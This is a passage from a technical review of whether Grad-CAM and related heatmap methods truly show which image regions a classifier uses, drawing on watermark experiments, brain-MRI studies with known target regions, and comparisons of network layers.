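Adding a signal is not enough, because the network may ignore it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) solved this by randomly assigning labels to photographs of two bird species, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of only 50%.

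It could do better by luck, but the probability is easy to calculate. With 200 test images, the chance of getting at least 95% right by guessing is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\frac{1}{2^{200}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44} .$$

The researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A network this accurate must be using the signal, so the share of each map that falls inside the region where the signal could appear should be close to 100%. The researchers measured this share for the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

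None of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. That is a lift of about 1.7, compared with 2.5 for a perfect map. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied more on the signal, but the maps from most methods showed little or no corresponding trend.

ResNet-34 ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM was equivalent to CAM in this experiment and the averaging of gradients can't have caused its errors. The remaining possible causes are the coarse grid, the way the final layer represents the signal, and Grad-CAM's inability to show certain kinds of evidence.

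One such kind is the absence of a signal. A network can classify an image as negative because it has no watermark, and a correct map should highlight the area where the watermark would have been. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that the maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs the negative class by default when it detects none. A map of positive activations then has nothing to highlight, as with the lesion in the earlier example that suppressed a healthy-tissue channel.

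The experiment is limited as evidence about medical images because watermarks differ from lesions, and random labels don't require the network to learn anything about birds. A real classifier combines many features, some of which overlap with the lesion. Siegel and colleagues avoid altering the images by using brain scans in which the true location is known. Still, the planted signals are a useful minimum test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model, in which researchers train a network that has to use a known feature and check that the chosen method reveals it.

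### Small signals and diffuse ones

The five signals in the bird experiment ranged from small to diffuse. The watermark was a short text, in some runs only 7 pixels high. Two others changed the colours or added random pixels in a vertical stripe. Another blurred the edges of the picture, and the last dimmed its centre. How well the maps revealed a signal depended strongly on its type, and making the signal more visible helped consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.

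This test somewhat favours coarse maps when the feature is the watermark. The watermark's position varied within a rectangle, and the researchers counted the whole rectangle as the target, so a Grad-CAM map could score well without locating the text itself.

Even with better localisation, diffuse signals would be hard to interpret. If a map correctly highlights the blurred edge of a photograph, the reader still can't tell from it whether the network used the blur, the colour or the trees. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but the reader has to guess what it is, which is much harder with blur than with a hospital tag.

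Adebayo and colleagues found this difference on medical images. They tested four methods that trace gradients back to the pixels, but not Grad-CAM. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and required the answer to change to the class linked with the signal more than 85% of the time. All four methods could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but none reliably revealed the blur.

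To find even a visible signal, the user has to look at an image that contains it and explain the score for the right class. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may do neither. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend various dog classifiers for use. Participants who didn't know what to look for did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers, whatever explanations they saw. Even after the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, heatmaps didn't lead them to reject the faulty models. Only a score for how strongly a model depends on a concept the user names in advance did. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts.

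### A highlighted signal may not be a used one

Maps can also highlight a feature that the network does not use. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when it did not.

Clark and colleagues studied this problem with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on data where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. A second group saw the watermark on half of each species, and a third never saw it. The first group relied on the watermark, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer indicated the species. The second group scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

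The maps hardly reflected this difference. The presence of the watermark in a test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance fell on that area, but whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

A watermark that carries no information about the class can still affect a network's calculations. If it covers part of a dog, the network may need to detect it to subtract it from the fur beneath. A heatmap can then defensibly highlight the watermark, but the highlight doesn't prove that the network is using it as a shortcut.

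Clark and colleagues tested methods that produce pixel-level maps, which tend to pick up edges. They did not test Grad-CAM, and their result may apply to it only partly. Grad-CAM's final-layer maps are too coarse to trace edges, and they passed Arun and colleagues' test with random weights. Passing shows that the maps depend on the network but doesn't guarantee that every highlighted object influenced the answer.

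### Removing the finding

A more direct way to test the model is to remove the finding from the image and see whether the class score falls, as Jaheen did with mammograms. Together with the heatmap, the result suggests whether the map or the model is at fault.

| Does the map mark the lesion? | Does the score fall when the lesion is removed? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network used the lesion and the map shows it |
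| No | Yes | The network used the lesion and the map missed it |
| No | No | The network relied on something else |
| Yes | No | The map is misleading |

The reverse experiment is to hide the disease and check whether the network can still classify the images. If it does much better than chance without the relevant region, it must be using information from elsewhere. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and of photographs of the back of the eye, and found a possible shortcut in one of the collections of eye photographs.

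A score that stays the same is harder to interpret than one that falls. Let *a* be the evidence from a pneumothorax and *b* the evidence from a chest tube, and suppose the score levels off at 1:

$$y = (a + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the score is 1. Removing either one leaves it at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Zhou, Booth and colleagues warn that tests which remove one feature at a time would wrongly treat the first feature removed as useless. Saturation makes Grad-CAM fail here too. The last two rows of the table are therefore less certain than the others, unless one also removes the suspected shortcut.

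Retraining the network on images without the feature does not solve this. The new network may reach the same accuracy using the chest tube alone, even if the original relied entirely on the pneumothorax, so its accuracy does not establish which feature the original used.

Like occlusion, removal may produce an image unlike anything in the training data. It can also leave information behind if the filled area follows the outline of the finding. Zhou, Booth and colleagues give the example of cutting a dog out of a photograph, which leaves a dog-shaped hole.

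## What happened on brain scans where the true location was known?

In a study posted in August 2025, Siegel and colleagues had a network predict numbers that depend on one known part of the brain, so a heatmap that misses that part is wrong about what the network used. They left the images unaltered, which avoids the unusual reactions a network may have to an image with a lesion removed or a watermark added.

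The researchers used 3D versions of ResNet-50 and about 45,000 brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. Grad-CAM was an obvious method to test because it was so common in the field. In their tally of one medical imaging review, brain studies had used Grad-CAM or CAM 23 times and the next most common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, five times.

### A target that depends on one region

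UK Biobank supplies measurements computed from each scan, such as the volume of the left hippocampus or the thickness of a particular fold of the cortex. Hippocampal volume correlates with the rest of the brain. People with large heads tend to have large hippocampi, and as people age the hippocampus shrinks while the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities) grow. A network could therefore estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles, which are easier to see, and a heatmap that highlighted the ventricles would then be correct.

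To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues subtracted whatever the rest of the brain could predict. For the hippocampus, they started with 99 measurements of structures below the cortex and discarded every hippocampal one, on both sides of the brain. They then applied principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements as a few components, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. Finally, they fitted the raw volume $v$ as a weighted sum of the first $n$ components $c_j$ and kept only the remainder:

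$$r = v - \Big(b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j c_j\Big)$$

The corrected target $r$ is how much larger or smaller a person's hippocampus is than expected from the rest of the brain. For cortical targets, 444 cortical measurements were used in the same way.

A larger $n$ removes more of the shared variation but also some of the local signal. The researchers chose $n$ by eye, using maps of how strongly each voxel's brightness correlated with the corrected target. Targets below the cortex needed 15 to 75 components, and cortical targets needed 100 to 425. For the brightness of the right pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the correction raised the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the target region from 15% to 100%. It worked less well for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a fold of cortex, where the share rose from 7% to 52%.

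### The masking check

Correlations with single voxels can miss a signal spread over many voxels, so the researchers blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks on the altered scans. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. R² fell to 0.04 or less for nine of the ten targets, including the pallidum, where it fell from 0.74 to 0.00. For the tenth, brain stem volume, it fell from 0.77 to 0.31.

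If a network retrained without a feature still succeeds, the result doesn't show whether the original network used that feature, as in the earlier example of the pneumothorax and the chest tube. Here the retrained networks failed. The original networks must have used the target region, because the rest of the scan was almost useless without it.

The check is less precise at the region's edge. The manuscript gives the blanked-out margin around each region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. With a 20 mm margin, the check would only show that the signal lies within 20 mm of the region. In addition, the masking networks were ResNet-18s, while the heatmaps came from ResNet-50s.

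The check also can't rule out that a network uses the rest of the brain as context. Suppose a hippocampus has volume $v = g + r$, where $g$ is the volume expected from the rest of the brain and $r$ is the corrected target. Suppose also that $g$ and $r$ are independent and have the same variance across people. The table shows the best R² a network could reach from different parts of the scan.

| What the network sees | What it can work out | Best R² for $r$ |
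|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus only | $v$ | 0.5 |
| Hippocampus and the rest of the brain | $v$ and $g$, so $r = v - g$ | 1 |
| Rest of the brain only | $g$ | 0 |

The last row shows the masking check, where the result is zero even though a network with the full scan would benefit greatly from using the whole brain. Statisticians call $g$ a suppressor variable because it has no relation to the target by itself but improves predictions made from another variable.

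Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement and argue that a useful map should still rank the target region highest. But it contradicts their claim in the main text that one can confidently treat any highlight outside the region as an error of the method. A map that omits the target region is a clearer failure, since no network could have made the prediction without using that region.

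### How the maps were scored

The study's main comparison method is SmoothGrad. It adds random noise to a scan 20 times, computes the gradient of the output with respect to every voxel each time, and averages the results. This cancels some of the erratic variation between neighbouring gradients, and the map keeps the full resolution of the scan.

The researchers scored each map by the share of its mass inside the target region. They also divided the brain into regions with an atlas, ranked the regions by the 99th percentile of the map's values in each, and counted a hit if the true region was in the top three. If they merged the left and right versions of each region, as they did in their brain-age analysis, there were 101 regions and a random ranking would score a hit about 3% of the time.

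This rule is more lenient than the pointing game because the true region only has to rank in the top three. A coarse map can still fail because several small regions may lie near the peak of one broad patch, which can push the true region below third place.

### Hit rates at four depths

ResNet-50 has four groups of layers. Siegel and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer of each group and published hit rates for eight of the ten targets.

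| Target | Group 1 (earliest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (final layer) | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
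| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

Grad-CAM's hit rate at the final layer ranged from 0.00 for the putamen and the short insular gyrus to 0.84 for the caudate. Moving one layer group back raised the rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65 but lowered the rate for the caudate to 0.08. The rate at the earliest group never exceeded 0.05. Even if the best layer for each target were known in advance, Grad-CAM would average only 0.52, compared with 0.99 for SmoothGrad.

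SmoothGrad's maps sometimes also strongly highlighted places more than 2 cm from the target. This happened in 22% of scans for the postcentral gyrus and in at most 5% of scans for the other seven targets.

Several of Grad-CAM's rates are close to 0 or well above one half, probably because the researchers aligned every brain to a common template. Each region therefore lies over nearly the same cells of Grad-CAM's grid in every person. A region that falls between cells in one scan does so in nearly all of them, whereas a small object's position relative to the cells can vary across a set of photographs. The thousands of scans behind each rate are thus far from independent tests of the grid. The table also gives no results for networks retrained from different starting weights. Arun and colleagues' comparison of two chest X-ray classifiers suggests that retraining might change individual entries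 considerably.

### Does the table rule out resolution as the cause?

Siegel and colleagues conclude from these hit rates that the resolution of the activation maps does not explain Grad-CAM's failure. The number of cells in the maps helps to test this. Their network follows a design for video from Hara, Kataoka and Satoh's *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?* (2017). By the final layer, it shrinks the time axis by a factor of 16 and the other two axes by 32. Brain scans have no time axis, so one spatial axis takes its place and gets a finer grid than the other two.

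The cell sizes below are calculated from the scans' voxel width of 1 mm. The grids in the table assume a crop of 160 by 192 by 160 voxels, which Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025) used for the same kind of network in *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?* A hippocampus has a volume of roughly 3.5 cm³.

| Group | Grid | Cell size (mm) | Cells filled by a hippocampus | Average hit rate, eight targets |
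|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 × 48 × 40 | 2 × 4 × 4 | 109 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 40 × 24 × 20 | 4 × 8 × 8 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 20 × 12 × 10 | 8 × 16 × 16 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 4 (final) | 10 × 6 × 5 | 16 × 32 × 32 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

In the final layer, a single cell is about 16 cm³, more than four times the volume of the hippocampus, so we would expect a poor map from that layer. In group 2, the hippocampus fills 14 cells, more than the eight a compact 3D target needs for a reliable peak, although it is long and thin, so in places it is only one or two cells wide. The hit rate in group 2 was still only 0.06, so a finer grid was not enough to make Grad-CAM work.

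The coarse grid may still have done harm at the final layer. An earlier layer has simpler features as well as smaller cells, and much more of the network lies between it and the output. Averaging the gradients is harmless at the final layer of a ResNet but starts to discard information one group earlier, so the finer grid comes with worse weights. For the hippocampus, the finer grid may have helped more than the worse weights hurt, and the opposite may be true for the caudate, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

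Comparing targets of different sizes at one layer avoids this problem. For another analysis, Siegel and colleagues had grouped the same eight targets by type of measurement, with a smaller and a larger target in each group. If the grid were the main obstacle, Grad-CAM should localise the larger targets better.

| Type of measurement | Smaller target, final-layer hit rate | Larger target, final-layer hit rate |
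|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Pallidum, 0.71 | Putamen, 0.00 |
| Volume | Caudate, 0.84 | Hippocampus, 0.06 |
| Thickness | Short insular gyrus, 0.00 | Postcentral gyrus, 0.14 |
| Area | Gyrus rectus, 0.61 | Orbital gyrus, 0.68 |

The smaller targets averaged 0.54 and the larger ones 0.22. This supports the researchers' view better than their comparison of layers does, but it is still weak evidence. The structures below the cortex all fill less than one cell of the final grid, and at that scale a target's position relative to the cells can matter more than its size.

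SmoothGrad's maps nearly always highlight the right region, so a more direct test would average each map over the blocks of the final grid, enlarge it again by interpolation and recompute the hit rate. If the rate stayed near 0.99, a coarse grid could not explain Grad-CAM's misses. If it fell sharply, the grid alone could cause them. Using HiResCAM at groups 1 to 3 would show separately how much Grad-CAM's gradient averaging lowers the hit rate. The study reports neither test.

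### Evidence that lowers the output

The eight targets in the table are continuous measurements, so the networks perform regression and output a number that can be above or below the average. A region can be essential to the prediction because it lowers that number, but Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes such evidence.

Siegel and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it so that both positive and negative evidence would count. This works for SmoothGrad, whose maps contain positive and negative values. But pytorch-grad-cam, the library they used for Grad-CAM, sets negative totals to zero before it returns the map, so taking the absolute value cannot recover the negative evidence. The researchers do not mention changing this step.

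The ReLU could erase the whole map even when a network predicts well. For example, a network could predict the brightness of the putamen with a single final-layer channel that responds to dark tissue there and has a weight of −1. A darker putamen gives a stronger activation and a lower output, so the predictions can be excellent. But the weighted sum is negative over the putamen in every scan, so the ReLU leaves the map blank. Another network could make the same predictions with a channel that responds to bright tissue and has a weight of +1, and its map would highlight the putamen every time. Training does not favour either arrangement.

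This might explain why the putamen scored 0.00 and the pallidum 0.71, even though both targets measure brightness and the putamen is larger. Nobody seems to have checked, but an easy test would be to also compute the Grad-CAM map for the negated output, which reverses the sign of every weight, or to take the absolute value before the ReLU.

### Results for diffuse targets

The next targets combined separate regions. Siegel and colleagues invented two "artificial diseases", each defined by one corrected cortical measurement and one from below the cortex. In the first, a person counted as a patient if the area of the gyrus rectus was above the 60th percentile and the volume of the caudate was at or below the 40th. The second combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The researchers excluded everyone between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measurement, which left about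 29,000 people for each disease.

The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. About three quarters of each group were healthy, so always answering "healthy" would have been only slightly less accurate. The networks had learned something about the regions, but some of the weaker maps may reflect weak classifiers.

In the third task, the network predicted the volume of white matter lesions around the ventricles, and R² reached 0.93. Automatic outlines of each person's lesions served as the reference. The researchers cite these lesions as an example of evidence too simple and too small for Grad-CAM's final layer, so this task is their most relevant to subtle findings. By contrast, a target such as the brightness of the putamen is only partly low-level, because an early filter can measure brightness but the network must also recognise which tissue is the putamen.

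Grad-CAM still failed on the lesions, while SmoothGrad matched their positions best of all the methods tested. But SmoothGrad's maps for individual people were less sharp for lesions than for single regions. The sign problem probably matters less for lesions than for single regions, because more lesion tissue means a higher output, so it is unlikely to explain all of Grad-CAM's poor results. Using earlier layers did not help much with any kind of target. Maps from groups 1 and 2 had a smaller share of their mass inside the target than maps from the deeper groups in every task but one.

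The evidence about location is weaker for lesions than for single regions. The researchers did not subtract the influence of the rest of the brain from the lesion volume, and they report no masking check for it. Older people tend to have more lesions and larger ventricles, so the network may have relied partly on the ventricles. A map that highlighted the ventricles would score lower even if it correctly showed what the network used.

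The last task, predicting a person's age, has no known true location. The researchers compared the 17 highest-ranked regions in each map with 17 regions that a meta-analysis had linked to ageing. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped strongly with the meta-analysis, whereas a random ranking of the 101 regions would give an overlap of about 17%. This comparison tests only whether a map is plausible, because a network could predict age well from a few of the regions.

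The choice of method can still change a medical conclusion. The researchers compared age-prediction maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. In the Grad-CAM maps, enlarged ventricles contributed more to the patients' predicted age, as if the network were treating signs of the disease as signs of ageing. In the SmoothGrad maps, the ventricles contributed less in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the disease. Both patterns reappeared when the researchers retrained the network.

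### The reversal on photographs

Siegel and colleagues suspected that Grad-CAM suits photographs better than brain scans. To test this, they ran the same methods on a 2D ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 7,769 outlines of objects that covered no more than half of the picture. The ranking reversed. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation now placed a large share of their mass on the target, and SmoothGrad did comparatively badly. (The colour charts in the study exaggerate the contrast, because they rescale every row to run from the worst method to the best.)

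The researchers attribute the reversal to how brain scans differ from photographs. Photographs contain objects with sharp edges and recognisable parts, while brain scans contain subtle differences without clear boundaries. The researchers argue that Grad-CAM's assumptions fit only photographs, and that SmoothGrad transfers better because it relies less on assumptions about how a network builds up its features.

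The reversal shows that success on photographs is a poor guide to success on scans. But the two experiments differ in several ways besides the type of image, including the size of the target. An object that covers a quarter of a photograph fills about 12 of the 49 cells in the final layer, while a hippocampus fills a fifth of one cell. That difference alone could make Grad-CAM succeed on photographs and fail on scans, even if brain structures had as many recognisable parts as cats.

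The ImageNet experiments also favoured Grad-CAM in how they handled negative evidence. The researchers explained the score for the correct class and discarded negative values from every method, which Grad-CAM's ReLU already does. In the brain experiments they wanted both positive and negative evidence, but Grad-CAM could supply only the positive.

SmoothGrad may also have scored lower on photographs because it lost points for correctly marking background that the networks used. The researchers verified by masking that the networks trained on brain scans needed the target region, but they did not check this for the objects in ImageNet. Photographs also have no common template, so the networks have to recognise objects in any position, which may affect how they arrange evidence in the final layer.

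Other results from the brain scans fit the idea that a method's assumptions matter, but they don't show which one. Input times gradient and DeepLift, which compares a scan's activations with those for an average scan, also did well. Both produce maps at voxel resolution, keep a separate value for every position and record positive and negative evidence. Grad-CAM has none of these properties, so its gap to the better methods could come from any of them. Fine resolution alone is not enough. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works at voxel level, but with the rules commonly used for photographs, it strongly highlighted places more than 2 cm from the short insular gyrus in 86% to 99% of scans.

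### A second architecture and later work

Siegel and colleagues repeated their main analyses with a 3D DenseNet-121, using the same training procedure. Its predictions were about as accurate as ResNet-50's. The methods also ranked in the same pattern, with SmoothGrad doing well at every stage and Grad-CAM failing to do so, which shows that the result is not specific to ResNet-50.

However, the second network, DenseNet, probably did not differ from ResNet on the disputed point. In the version by Hara and colleagues, DenseNet shrinks the scan by the same factors as ResNet and also ends in global average pooling. If the study's DenseNet does the same, its final-layer cells are as large as ResNet's. The researchers left transformers and other types of scan for future work, and all their data came from UK Biobank.

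No independent replication seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. A University of Tübingen project, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* (2026–2028), is developing the same kind of corrected targets, and its researchers plan to test explanation methods on several architectures. Three of the original researchers, Siegel, Ritter and Schulz, belong to the institute that hosts the project, so it would extend the study rather than check it independently.

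*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tested seven measures of explanation quality on scans from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. Many common measures had almost no correlation with clinical evidence, and some depended more on the network's architecture than on the quality of the explanation. The only measure that did well throughout was how similar the explanation maps remained when the researchers retrained the network from different random weights. Applying it to the eight single-region targets would help show whether Grad-CAM's uneven hit rates come from the regions or from chance differences in training.

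*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (November 2026) also found poor localisation, but a smaller advantage for pixel-level methods. It compared heatmaps with expert outlines on 165 images, in which the tumour covered an average of 1.6% of the image. Across the networks, Grad-CAM and its variants had lifts between 0.25 and 6.2, and the best pointing game score was 25.5%. Integrated gradients and LIME, a method that hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, had lifts between 1.4 and 3.0. They beat chance more consistently than the Grad-CAM family, but the best Grad-CAM-type map had about twice their highest lift. The reported comparison with chance did not include SmoothGrad, and the networks may not have relied on the tumours that the experts outlined.

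## Does moving Grad-CAM to another layer help on other kinds of image?

On the brain scans, the best layer for Grad-CAM varied from target to target, and no layer was reliable. Three studies of other kinds of image also drew maps from several layers of a single network. An earlier layer gave better maps of diseased leaves and infected blood cells, while the final layer gave better maps of merging galaxies.

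### Diseased leaves

In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease*, Toda and Okura (2019) trained an InceptionV3 network on photographs of single leaves against a plain background. The network sorted leaves from 14 crops into 38 classes, such as potato leaves with early blight, and was 97.15% accurate.

In images of one disease each of corn, potato and strawberry, Grad-CAM maps from the last block, Mixed10, highlighted most of the leaf. Maps from much earlier layers, between Conv2 and Mixed0, marked the lesions better. The Mixed10 maps have a 7 by 7 grid, with cells 32 pixels wide. With InceptionV3's usual strides, the earlier layers' grids range from 112 by 112 down to 28 by 28, so their cells are only 2 to 8 pixels wide.

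The lesions don't seem to fit the assumption that a network builds up its target from parts. Some channels in the first few layers already responded to the yellow and brown patches. Toda and Okura also generated artificial images that strongly activate single channels. For deeper channels, these images showed object-like shapes in a network trained on ImageNet, but blurred patterns in a few colours in the leaf network.

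The deepest layers were also unnecessary. Toda and Okura removed everything after the Mixed5 block, attached a new pooling and output layer and retrained. The resulting network had a quarter of the original parameters, and its accuracy was practically unchanged at 97.14%. Removing each further block lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A network that ended at Mixed0 would therefore lose roughly five points, so the layers just after the ones with the best maps still contributed to accuracy.

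The evidence for the maps themselves is weak. Toda and Okura outlined the lesions by hand but compared the maps with the outlines only by eye. They also used a modified Grad-CAM, in which each ReLU also blocks negative gradients on the backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found that this hardly affected localisation at the final layer, where the error was 59.14% with the modification and 59.65% without it. In the leaf network it changes nothing at Mixed10, because no ReLU lies between that block and the class score. But gradients pass through many ReLUs on the way back to Conv2, so the modification may have removed much of the noise there, and ordinary Grad-CAM might do worse.

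The best layer can also differ between networks for the same task. Earlier researchers reported that another method, the explanation map, marks leaf lesions best at the first convolutional layer. In Toda and Okura's network, it produced nothing meaningful at that layer but worked at Conv4 and Mixed0. Toda and Okura suggest that the earlier network could detect lesions at its first layer because its training pictures had no background, whereas theirs first had to separate the leaf from the background.

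### Infected blood cells

*MalariAI* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the layer. It used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that also gives each channel a single weight but computes it from positive gradients only, counting some cells more than others. The classifier, EfficientNet-B0, received crops only 64 pixels wide, so its final grid was 2 by 2.

In the earlier example of lift, maps from this layer scored no better than a uniform map. Apurba and colleagues then tested four earlier blocks without retraining the classifier. Only one, with a 4 by 4 grid, beat chance by more than a trivial margin. On 326 correctly classified crops of infected cells, its maps had 88.31% of their mass inside the box, compared with 83.46% for a uniform map. This is a lift of 1.06, while a perfect map would reach 1.20.

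The block that helped was the deepest of the four. The block just before it also had a 4 by 4 grid but did not help, so the grid alone cannot explain the improvement. The other two blocks, which have finer grids of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 in the standard EfficientNet-B0, did not help either.

However, the final layer could not have scored above chance in this test, whatever its map looked like. The software enlarges the layer's 2 by 2 map by bilinear interpolation. In the enlarged map, the values at any pixel and its mirror images across the vertical midline, the horizontal midline and both always add up to the sum of the four original cells. Because each crop is centred on the annotated box, the box consists of complete sets of these four pixels, so its average brightness equals that of the whole crop, apart from rounding.

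A 4 by 4 map can beat chance without any information about the image. A map that highlighted only the four central squares in every crop would have nearly all its mass inside a typical box. Comparing the better layer's map with this fixed one would show whether the layer responds to the individual blood cell. The test would still not show whether the map finds the parasite, because the box surrounds the whole blood cell.

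### Merging galaxies

Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *DeepMerge*, trained a small network to recognise merging galaxies in simulated telescope images 75 pixels wide. It correctly classified 79% of clean images and 76% of images with realistic noise. The network has three convolutional layers, with grids 75, 37 and 18 cells wide.

They drew a Grad-CAM map at each layer for one clean image and found that localisation improved towards the output. They judged this by eye, without an outline of the evidence to compare the maps with.

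Moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer would have helped little with this network. Its final grid has 324 cells, each about 4 pixels wide, so a target needs to cover only 1.2% of the image to fill four cells. Each cell in an earlier layer also covers less of the galaxy. The receptive field, calculated from the filter and pooling sizes, is 5 pixels wide at the first layer and 20 at the third. In galaxies that the network classified as merging, the final-layer maps tended to highlight large, complex regions at the galaxies' edges, and a window 5 pixels wide shows little of such a region.

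### What separates the cases?

| | Leaf lesions | Infected blood cells | Merging galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV3 | EfficientNet-B0 | Three convolutional layers |
| Final grid | 7 × 7 | 2 × 2 | 18 × 18 |
| Grid with the best maps | 112 × 112 to 28 × 28 | 4 × 4 | 18 × 18 |
| Target | Patches of colour and texture | Whole blood cell | Disturbed or paired galaxies |
| Surroundings | Plain background | Narrow margin of the crop | Dark sky |
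| Evidence | Three diseases, by eye | 326 crops, measured | One image, by eye |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because an earlier layer helped only in the two networks with very coarse final grids. A target that fills four cells covers 8.2% of the picture on a 7 by 7 grid and the entire picture on a 2 by 2 grid. The galaxy network's final grid is finer than VGG-16's, so success at its final layer is weak evidence that the final layer would also work with the 7 by 7 maps common in medicine.

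Simple colour and texture probably helped on the leaves, because early channels can detect them directly. But a simple target is not enough, since Siegel and colleagues found that earlier layers hardly helped with white matter lesions, which are also simple.

The plain background may explain part of this difference. A channel that responds to brown patches marks the lesions well if nothing else is brown. A brain scan, however, can contain healthy tissue as bright as the lesions. Even the leaf network's Mixed0 maps tended to highlight the background and the outline of the leaf when the classification was wrong. Toda and Okura take this as a clue to the cause of the errors, although early layers often respond to outlines anyway.

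Network depth explains the pattern less well. Grad-CAM localised poorly at layers before the final one in all seven networks that Rao and colleagues tested, but InceptionV3 is also deep and its early maps looked good. The modified backward pass could explain this exception. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by pasting the same leaves onto cluttered backgrounds and comparing the layers again, with and without the modification.

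No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the effect of changing only the Grad-CAM layer on images of breast microcalcifications, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina) or surface defects. Such a test needs images with the lesions or defects outlined, which many datasets lack. For example, *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports only a visual review of its Grad-CAM maps because its images had no lesion outlines.

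A comparison of networks on surface defects suggests that a layer that suits one network may not suit another. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) scores heatmaps pixel by pixel using AUROC. Grad-CAM scored 0.752 with EfficientNet-B0 but 0.485 with ResNet-50, slightly worse than guessing. Both networks normally shrink the image by a factor of 32, so if the maps came from their final layers, grid size cannot explain the difference.

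### Choosing the layer that looks right

Many researchers choose a layer without measuring localisation. Some follow convention. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025), for example, averages maps from two late groups of ResNet-50 layers and cites the original Grad-CAM research to support using late layers. Others look at the maps and choose the layer that seems most informative.

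Julian, Dou and colleagues did this with images of the retina in *Ophthalmic imaging as a measure of cardiovascular and neurological health* (2025). They trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. They then looked for links between these numbers and conditions such as heart disease and dementia. To see which part of the eye a number described, they applied Grad-CAM to that number instead of a class score.

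Julian and colleagues chose the third convolutional layer because maps from the earliest layers lacked meaning and those from the deepest were too coarse. The network for colour photographs had five of these layers, and the one for cross-sectional scans had four. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes the same trade-off for ordinary classifiers.

When the third layer did not give an interpretable map, Julian and colleagues used a neighbouring layer or a related method, and noted the change in the figure legend. This procedure favours maps that match recognisable anatomy. A number may not depend on any single structure in the eye, and trying several layers makes it more likely that one map will suggest a structure by chance. The researchers did, however, describe some numbers as impossible to localise.

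The effect of choosing by appearance can be large. Suppose a lesion covers 5% of each image, and five layers produce maps whose peaks fall at random. Any one layer hits the lesion in 5% of images. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23 .$$

Someone who picks the best-looking layer for each image would therefore report a hit rate of 23% from maps that contain no information. Choosing one layer for all images inflates the hit rate less if there are many images. With 100 images, the best of the five layers would score about 7.5% on average. Both effects are smaller in practice because maps from neighbouring layers are usually similar.

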